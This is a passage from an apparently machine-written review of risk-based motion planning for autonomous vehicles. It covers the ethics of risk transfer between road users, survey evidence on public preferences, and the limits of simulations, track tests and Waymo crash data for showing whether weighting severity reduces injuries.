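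It is less clear how much safer anyone would be, because the other road users in the simulation did not react to the ego vehicle. A real driver who can't predict what an autonomous vehicle will do may brake suddenly or swerve, which could cause a crash. In the simulation, this uncertainty only raised the driver's calculated risk. The 8.4% to 22.3% reduction is therefore a reduction in estimated risk, and part of it may only mean that the ego vehicle was more predictable.

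The test also gives little information about who would be hurt worse. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that a cyclist, for example, would suffer far more than the people in the car. But their energy-based severity formula behaved very differently when they switched perspectives, which would have made the comparison unreliable, so they kept most of the speed calculation the same for both. The differences therefore came mainly from uncertainty, and they expect larger ones with a better severity model.

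Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues doesn't account for differences between road users in either uncertainty or severity. They are right about uncertainty but not about severity, because that planner calculates a separate harm for each person. A planner could combine these harm values with the estimates of what other drivers can predict.

### The helmet and the lane position

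A well-known case in the ethics of automated vehicles tests whether minimising expected loss is fair. A car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. The helmet reduces the likely injury, so a planner that minimises expected loss hits the rider who took more care. If the harm is 0.3 with a helmet and 0.5 without, the equality term and the penalty for the greatest harm also favour hitting the helmeted rider. Only responsibility could favour hitting the rider without a helmet, if the law requires helmets.

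The usual response is to leave helmets out of the calculation, as planners do with age. The harm model of Geisslinger and colleagues already does this, because it distinguishes only between people inside and outside vehicles. If the planner then hit each rider half the time, average harm would be 0.4 instead of 0.3. Many people might accept that increase to avoid penalising riders who protect themselves. An unavoidable crash with one of two riders would be rare in practice, but a planner that accounted for helmets could give a helmeted cyclist slightly less room on every trip.

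A second case comes from a patent granted to Google in 2014. An autonomous vehicle in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It can make itself safer by moving away from the truck towards the car. The patent also allows a vehicle to keep further from vulnerable road users, so the method does not always favour the ego vehicle.

In an invented version, a collision with the truck causes a harm of 0.4 to the ego vehicle's passenger and 0.02 to the truck driver. A collision with the small car causes a harm of 0.1 to the passenger and 0.2 to the small car's driver. Over a very long distance, a vehicle in the centre of its lane would average one collision with each. Moving left or right changes those averages.

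| | Centre of the lane | Closer to the small car |
|---|---|---|
| Expected collisions with the truck | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Expected collisions with the small car | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Risk to the ego vehicle's passenger | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Risk to the truck driver | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Risk to the small car's driver | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Total risk | 0.720 | 0.702 |

The move reduces total risk by 2.5% but raises the risk to the small car's driver by 50%. That driver has not agreed to this and gets nothing in return. If people on low incomes are more likely to drive small cars, using the same software in many vehicles would also shift injuries towards them.

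The equality term doesn't prevent the transfer, because the passenger starts with the highest risk and moving some of it to the small car's driver makes the three risks more equal. The average difference falls from 0.32 to 0.25. The greatest possible harm is 0.4 in both positions, and nobody has broken a rule. To penalize the transfer, a planner would have to compare each person's risk with what that risk would have been without it, and none of the four terms does this.

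### Lower total risk with new victims

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, raise a similar objection to judging a whole fleet by its total harm. They agree that autonomous vehicles should cause less harm than human drivers but argue that this is not enough. They cite, for example, a fleet that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which saves 900 lives on balance but leaves pedestrians worse off.

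A European Commission expert group recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. This rule would forbid the move towards the small car if drivers of small cars count as a category. The choice of categories matters because almost any change makes some group worse off if a regulator divides people finely enough. Koopman and Widen are most concerned about vulnerable groups, such as children, road workers and people with disabilities.

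A low total loss can also hide negligent driving. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. A court would not excuse a human driver who did this on the grounds that the driver had saved lives elsewhere, and Koopman and Widen want the same standard for software. A planner that only minimised expected loss and delay could drive this way, because it would calculate that rolling through a junction that looks empty adds a tiny risk and is certain to save time. Tesla had to recall vehicles that failed to stop fully at stop signs. Koopman and Widen say that manufacturers who find a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it instead of breaking it.

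They suggest that in an emergency, when a vehicle is likely to harm someone, it should not steer towards anyone who was not already in danger. It could not avoid a tree by running over a pedestrian, even if hitting the tree would probably kill several passengers. This rule protects bystanders but gives little guidance in ordinary traffic, where every change of position slightly raises somebody's risk. The designer would also have to choose the probability at which harm counts as likely.

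The best reply is that the people saved matter too. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for deploying autonomous vehicles once they are about 10% safer than human drivers, because more people would die while waiting for better ones. In the example with 1,000 fewer occupant deaths, keeping the fleet off the road would save 100 pedestrians but let 1,000 occupants die. Most people are also sometimes pedestrians and sometimes car occupants, so deploying the fleet could make nearly everyone safer over a lifetime. That argument is weaker for children and for people who rarely travel by car.

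Koopman and Widen accept that preventing risk transfer may limit the safety benefit. Their case is most convincing when a manufacturer could easily avoid the transfer, for instance by changing a weight in the planner. The manufacturer is then choosing between two versions of the software, and the lives the fleet saves don't justify keeping the worse one. If no available version saves the 1,000 occupants without killing more pedestrians, the argument that the lives saved justify the transfer is much stronger.

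A transfer of risk from one group to another is also hard to detect early enough to act on. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 74 million miles, so even a fleet's total death rate takes a long time to measure. For a group that accounts for a tenth of deaths, an equally precise comparison would take roughly ten times as many miles. A regulator could make a much earlier comparison using the planners' own risk estimates for each group, but would have to trust them.

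### What people say they prefer

Surveys suggest that in crashes where someone must die, people want other people's cars to save the greatest number but want their own cars to protect the passengers. In six online studies published in 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan described a car that could save pedestrians only by killing its passengers. Participants approved of the sacrifice more when it saved more pedestrians, but they were much less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them. This conflict is known as the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles.

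Krügel and Uhl found no sign of this dilemma among the 1,807 people in their German survey, who positioned the self-driving car in much the same way whether or not they imagined themselves inside it. In a follow-up, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 people where between the two other vehicles their own chance of a collision would be lowest, and the average answer was the middle. This suggests that people in the main survey probably understood they were accepting extra risk for the sake of others.

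People may be more generous when they face a small chance of death than when they face certain death. They may also be more generous because their answers in a survey have no consequences for them. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the experiment with real money that participants would lose if their vehicle crashed.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. In every country, the vast majority considered the severity of an accident as well as its probability. The balance between the two hardly differed between countries, and the social dilemma again disappeared. Participants gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify.

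This agreement contrasts with the results of the Moral Machine experiment, which collected nearly 40 million judgements about unavoidable crashes and found three clusters of countries with different moral preferences. For example, the preference for saving younger people was weaker in the cluster of mainly Asian and Islamic countries. People may agree more easily about how much room a vehicle should leave than about who should be killed when a crash is unavoidable.

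These results are evidence against a planner that considers only probability, but they don't determine how much weight to give equality or responsibility. People who agree that severity matters can still disagree about how much extra risk a passenger should bear to protect a cyclist. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of technical, ethical and policy research, concludes that no moral framework for autonomous vehicles is universally accepted. It also warns that its ethical analysis draws mainly on Western philosophy and English-language scholarship.

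Philosophers also dispute whether public preferences should guide the software at all. Critics object that surveys of these preferences collect choices without the reasons behind them, that some preferences may be racist or otherwise indefensible, and that most participants have little experience of autonomous vehicles. Krügel defends his surveys by arguing that the public should have a say because its members bear the risks. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair also argue that the public must decide, even about whom a car should save.

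A survey can still inform the choice of a rule without settling it. If most people reject a rule, its designers owe them an explanation, and a popular rule may still need limits to protect minorities. Geisslinger and colleagues planned studies in which people would choose the weights in the cost function. Those studies could directly test preferences about equality and responsibility, unlike the task of positioning a car between two others.

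## What simulations, track tests and road data show

The direct way to test whether accounting for severity reduces injuries is to compare how badly people are hurt under two versions of the same planner, one that chooses by risk and one that chooses by collision probability alone. Several experiments come close but don't make that comparison. The most realistic are the track tests in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026).

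| Experiment | What differed between versions | Tests | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolksdorf and colleagues, 2023 | Planning for the average severity or for the worst possible collision | 36 simulations | Distance kept, deviation from the reference path |
| *RACP*, 2024 | How the planner handled other drivers' possible intentions | 30 overtaking and 100 T-junction simulations | Collision rate, speed, distance kept |
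| Li and Okhrin, 2025 | Training with or without a risk cost | 75 recorded traffic scenes | The planner's own risk estimates |
| Arab and colleagues, 2026 | Emergency steering or braking only | 1,165 simulated cases | Collisions avoided, impact speed |
| Tolksdorf and colleagues, 2026 | Emergency steering or braking | Track runs with a pedestrian dummy | Collisions avoided, impact speed, point of impact |

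None of the five isolates the effect of the severity term, and neither do the larger studies of how planners distribute risk. The baseline in the 2,000-scenario study left out both probability and severity, and every version in the 683-scenario study included severity.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fairer test of severity than deleting it from a planner's cost function would be to replace each harm value with the average, then adjust the weights until both versions make about the same progress. If harm averages 0.1, deleting it makes safety costs about ten times as large relative to delay and comfort. The car would then drive more slowly and probably crash less, even though its planner would treat mild and severe collisions alike.

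The researchers would also need an injury model that the planner doesn't use, because a planner that minimises a severity formula will usually score well on that formula whether or not the formula predicts injuries.

Such a test would have to be large. Suppose the probability-only version seriously injured someone in 1% of difficult scenarios and the version that also considered severity did so in 0.8%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 35,000 scenarios for each version. Running both versions in the same scenarios would reduce that number, but 75 or 100 would still be far too few.

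*Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Handling Unanticipated Behaviors* (2024) describes a planner that would make a good baseline. When an unexpected movement leaves it without a safe option, it picks the trajectory with the lowest collision probability. Its designers acknowledge that this may be the wrong choice, and give the example of one trajectory with a 40% chance of collision and 10% severity and another with a 30% chance and 20% severity. The planner would pick the second, although its expected loss is higher (0.06 versus 0.04). They suggest adding severity to the cost function but did not test this change.

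### Early simulations

The 2023 simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues show the value of including probability, not the value of including severity. Both controllers used the same severity formula, but only one took account of how likely each collision was. When uncertainty about the other vehicle was greatest, the worst-case controller stayed at least 20.3 metres away, measured between the vehicles' centres, and at times drove backwards. The controller that averaged over outcomes came much closer at every risk tolerance. Neither controller had a collision in any of the 36 runs, so there were no injuries to compare.

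In *RACP*, all the planners had to keep their risk below the same cap. The new planner, which prepared a separate continuation for each thing another driver might do, overtook in an average of 3.84 seconds without a collision. Another planner, which averaged over a tree of possible futures, took 4.68 seconds. A planner that looked for one trajectory safe against every predicted manoeuvre never overtook. One that considered only the most probable manoeuvre was the fastest, at 3.71 seconds, but had a collision rate of 2.74%. That rate can't be the share of the 30 runs that ended in a collision, because one collision in 30 runs would be 3.3%.

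The T-junction simulations had a similar pattern. The new planner averaged 7.0 m/s, compared with 6.1 m/s for the planner that guarded against everything. The planner that considered only the most likely manoeuvres averaged 7.4 m/s but again had collisions. The reported results are useful for understanding planning under uncertain intentions, but they do not include impact speeds or injuries.

The cap allows a smaller chance of a collision when the delta-v would be higher. Replacing it with one fixed limit on collision probability would have shown whether accounting for severity changes how the car drives, but the paper leaves a comparison of risk measures to future research.

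Tolksdorf and colleagues later refined their risk estimate and put the 2023 definition of risk into a real car for the track tests.

### A planner trained to reduce risk

Li and Okhrin trained their planner on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from American cities and tested it on 75 others. Their baseline had penalties for collisions but no cost for risk. Adding the risk cost and improving the training method cut the average risk score for other road users from 0.398 to 0.071, a drop of 82%, and the car's own from 0.082 to 0.029.

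Adding severity cannot explain the whole improvement, because the baseline also lacked the predicted collision probability. Another version subtracted the same risk cost from the planner's reward during training, and its score for others was 0.158. The remaining drop to 0.071 came from changes to the training method, including a firm limit on risk. Li and Okhrin also removed the planner's memory of earlier moments and its extra practice on rare dangerous events, but they did not train a version on collision probability alone.

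A "selfish" version that counted only the risk to the ego vehicle provides some indirect evidence. At the strictest limit, its score for others was still 0.099, about 75% below the baseline. Much of the benefit to others therefore seems to come from avoiding possible collisions in general, which a probability-only planner would also do.

The scores are also not literal chances of injury. The planner checks whether the vehicles' outlines would overlap if the other road user moved exactly as expected. If not, it sets the collision probability to zero. If they would, it uses the chance that the other road user ends up further from its expected position than the ego vehicle is. When the ego vehicle is exactly at that position, the result is 100% however uncertain the prediction is, even if the other road user could be anywhere within ten metres.

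This explains high risk scores such as the 0.7 that the baseline reached in one left turn, where no collision happened. Because harm never exceeds 1, a score of 0.7 means the estimated collision probability was at least 70%. The fall in average scores is good evidence that the trained planner crossed other people's expected paths less often, but much weaker evidence that it would injure fewer people.

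One test scene shows a plausible safety benefit. On a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic, the baseline tried to squeeze past a cyclist, while the trained planner stayed behind. A planner trained on collision probability alone might also have stayed behind, since squeezing past made a collision more likely too.

### Emergency steering in simulation

Arab and colleagues simulated a truck blocking the road at a T-junction. The ego vehicle approached at 30 to 72 km/h on a dry road, with 0.25 to 2.95 seconds left before impact. Braking alone avoided a collision in 45% of the 1,165 cases. Steering around the truck, with a controlled skid if necessary, avoided a collision in 81%. The average impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h.

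The comparison is between two sets of available manoeuvres, so it shows the value of being able to steer. A planner that minimised only collision probability would also have steered in the cases where steering avoided the truck and braking did not.

The average impact speeds of 18.9 km/h with braking and 9.0 km/h with steering probably count every avoided collision as an impact at 0 km/h, because Arab and colleagues describe the collisions that neither manoeuvre could prevent as high-energy. If so, the 55% of cases that still ended in a collision with braking had an average impact speed of about 34 km/h (18.9 / 0.55), and the 19% that did so with steering averaged about 47 km/h (9.0 / 0.19). Steering prevented many of the collisions that were easier to avoid and left a smaller, more violent group, so the higher average does not necessarily mean that steering made any particular crash worse.

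The same calculation casts doubt on the reported 75% cut in impact energy. That figure comes from squaring the average speeds, but energy depends on the square of each crash's speed. If every remaining crash happened at its group's average speed, total energy would fall by about a third.

Arab and colleagues also found only 22 cases (1.9%) in which the car could not avoid the truck but could still make the impact milder. At this junction, a car with enough room to slow down and soften the impact nearly always had enough room to steer clear, so a method for reducing severity after avoidance fails would rarely have helped. The figure may not apply elsewhere, because the simulation had one obstacle and a wide gap. In eight extra tests with different gaps, steering never avoided a collision when the gap was narrow.

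The 1.9% figure also leaves out choices made earlier, such as how fast to approach the junction, and cases in which avoiding one collision makes a worse one possible. It therefore doesn't measure how often severity matters to a planner.

### Track tests with a pedestrian dummy

Tolksdorf and colleagues began with German records of 1,541 pedestrians killed or seriously injured by cars. They designed their system for the four most common types of accident, which accounted for about three quarters of those casualties. They tested one situation on a track, where a car travelled at 50 km/h towards a dummy that emerged from behind an obstruction at a brisk walking pace. The car detected the dummy with its own camera and radar. It could brake or steer within its lane, and it picked the manoeuvre with the lowest estimated risk.

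The obstruction's position made braking the right response in some runs and steering in others. The car avoided the dummy by braking in 64.7% of the first group and by steering in 88.2% of the second. These percentages would fit 11 and 15 successes in 17 runs each. If so, either figure could easily be off by 15 or 20 percentage points. In other runs, the dummy passed just in front of the car but was not on a collision course, and the car still intervened half the time.

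In separate runs, the researchers allowed the car only to brake or only to steer. Braking avoided more collisions when the car could see the dummy early. With the obstruction 1.5 metres from the lane, steering did better, and at 1 metre only one steering run succeeded. When the car still hit the dummy, braking had always lowered the impact speed, and steering had always turned a frontal impact into a side impact. A side impact might be less harmful, but the researchers report no injury measurements from the dummy, so the tests can't show how a slower frontal impact compares with a faster side impact.

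The car's severity formula would have affected that choice. It depends almost entirely on the car's kinetic energy, because a walking pedestrian has very little. Suppose braking has a 40% chance of a collision at 25 km/h, while steering has a 20% chance of one at 50 km/h. Ignoring the extra weights for different parts of the car, the steering collision has four times the severity, so steering has twice the risk and the car brakes. A version that used only probability would steer. Running both versions on the same track would have directly tested the effect of severity.

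The researchers compared two decision methods in simulation, with 200 decisions at each level of uncertainty. One used the probability of a collision and the other used distance to the pedestrian. Both used the same severity formula, so the experiment, like the one in 2023, tested only the probability part of risk. The method that used probability chose correctly more often when the middle of the car's front would hit the pedestrian. For an impact near the corner, the two methods performed similarly unless the researchers switched off a preliminary collision check, which sometimes wrongly ruled out a collision.

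### Planners for unavoidable crashes

Research on crashes that a car can no longer prevent is most likely to test severity directly. Arab and colleagues cite several planners built for such crashes, including a crash-mitigation planner by Wang and others (2019), a data-driven method for minimising collision severity by Parseh and others (2021), and a planner for minimal injury risk by Guardini and others (2022). Parseh and others extended their work in 2023 to where the vehicle goes after the first impact. Müller's doctoral thesis, *Severity Estimation for Risk-based Motion Planning* (2023), focuses on the severity side of the calculation.

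Even a clear success in unavoidable crashes would only partly show whether severity estimates make driving safer. Every option in such a crash ends in a collision, so collision probability can't distinguish between them, and almost any reasonable severity measure should help. The effect in ordinary traffic is harder to predict. Severity estimates might lead a car to accept more minor collisions in exchange for fewer serious ones, but if the estimates were poor, the minor collisions could increase without any drop in serious ones.

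### Whether people drive this way

Some researchers defend risk-based planning on the grounds that people already drive like this. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink tested the idea in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (2020). Their model surrounds the road ahead with a "driver's risk field", which represents the driver's belief about where the car might end up. The field is strongest just in front of the car and becomes weaker and wider further along its expected path. The model multiplies the field at each point by the cost of hitting whatever is there, then adds up the results:

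*perceived risk = sum over all points of (field × cost)*

Suppose the field is 0.05 at a grass verge with a loss of 10, and 0.02 at an oncoming car with a loss of 100 (these numbers are invented). The verge contributes 0.5 to the perceived risk and the car contributes 2, so the simulated driver moves towards the verge even though it is more likely to be hit. The driver accepts any perceived risk below a threshold and slows down or steers when the risk exceeds it.

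With this one rule, the model reproduced patterns that earlier studies had found in seven situations, including bends, narrow lanes, car-following and oncoming traffic. That is impressive, since most models of driving cover only one kind of situation. But matching how people drive doesn't show that the rule is safe, because people crash. The cost term may also contribute little in some of the seven situations. For example, when a driver follows one car along an empty road, a model that gave every object the same cost could behave much the same with a different threshold.

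Kolekar's 2021 doctoral thesis compared calculated risk with the risk people feel, and Tolksdorf and colleagues cite it as having established a correlation between the two. In 2024, He, Happee and Wang proposed a model based on how hard it would be to avoid a collision, with an allowance for severity. They tested it on people's ratings of merging and obstacle-avoidance situations. It generally matched the ratings better than three earlier models but took the longest to compute.

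These results make it more plausible that passengers would feel comfortable with a planner that weighs severity, but they don't validate the planner's risk values. Calculated and perceived risk could correlate perfectly even if every calculated value were ten times too high. Passengers may also judge mainly the danger to themselves, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether the planner gives enough weight to a pedestrian's safety.

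### Crash rates on public roads

Driverless cars have now driven enough miles for meaningful comparisons with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often.

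Such a study is difficult because American companies must report even very minor contacts involving automated vehicles, while human drivers often report nothing. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash involving a driverless vehicle and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all the highly automated vehicles in the data, including those with someone at the wheel, only 22% of crashes passed or might have passed that test.

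The remaining bias probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the study compares Waymo crashes that should have been reported with crashes that human drivers did report. If people reported only half of the crashes they should have, the true human crash rate would be twice the reported one, and Waymo's would be 84% lower instead of 68%. The researchers' judgements about borderline cases could also have moved the figure in either direction.

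The 68% comes from a count of crashes, with no breakdown by injury. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's own researchers (Kusano and others) put the rate of crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury 85% below a human benchmark. The company has published updates as its mileage has grown.

That result is encouraging but rests on few events. Even with average human drivers, we would expect fewer than one death over that distance. Serious injuries are more common, but a small count still gives an imprecise estimate. If a fleet has had two serious-injury crashes, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2 crashes over the same distance.

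### Why crashes and serious injuries can fall by different amounts

Most crashes are mild, so a fleet can greatly reduce its crash count without preventing many serious injuries. In an invented example, human drivers have 390 mild crashes and 10 violent ones over a given distance. The chance of a serious injury is 1% in a mild crash and 50% in a violent one. Fleet A prevents 70% of the mild crashes and none of the violent ones, while Fleet B prevents 80% of the violent crashes and none of the mild ones.

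| | Mild crashes | Violent crashes | All crashes | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 390 | 10 | 400 | 8.9 |
| Fleet A | 117 | 10 | 127 | 6.2 |
| Fleet B | 390 | 2 | 392 | 4.9 |

Fleet A has 68% fewer crashes than human drivers but only 31% fewer serious injuries. Fleet B has 2% fewer crashes but 45% fewer serious injuries. A regulator that looked only at crash counts would strongly prefer Fleet A and see Fleet B as hardly better than human drivers.

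In Waymo's published figures, severe crashes appear to have fallen at least as much as crashes in general, so there is no reason there to think Waymo resembles Fleet A. But the example shows why the 68% can't be used as an injury figure.

Injury counts are biased in favor of driverless taxis because the taxis often travel empty between passengers, while a human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt. Some of the reduction in injuries could therefore come from empty trips rather than better driving, although empty trips would not reduce injuries to pedestrians or people in other cars.

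### Why fleet data cannot identify the planning rule

Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many ways besides how they weigh risk. They have sensors on all sides, their software doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted, and the company chooses where they operate. Any of these differences could reduce crashes, whether the planner uses probability times loss or probability alone. The 91% fall in running into other vehicles, for instance, is what one would expect from a system that continuously tracks the car in front and keeps its distance, which a probability-only planner would also do.

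Comparing two companies' fleets would not solve the problem, because their sensors, prediction models and service areas differ too, and outsiders don't know how each company's planner weighs severity.

A company could compare two versions of its planner by assigning them at random to otherwise identical cars in the same city. But if the fleet had one serious-injury crash every 30 million miles, reliably detecting a 20% difference in that rate between the versions would take more than 10 billion miles on each.

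Simulation is therefore the more practical way to compare the two versions of the planner. A company could take dangerous moments from its driving records, run both versions from each one, and estimate the injuries with a model fitted to separate crash data. The other simulated road users would have to react realistically, because a driver who sees a car braking may brake as well. Errors in their reactions could affect the injury estimates more than the difference between the two versions does.
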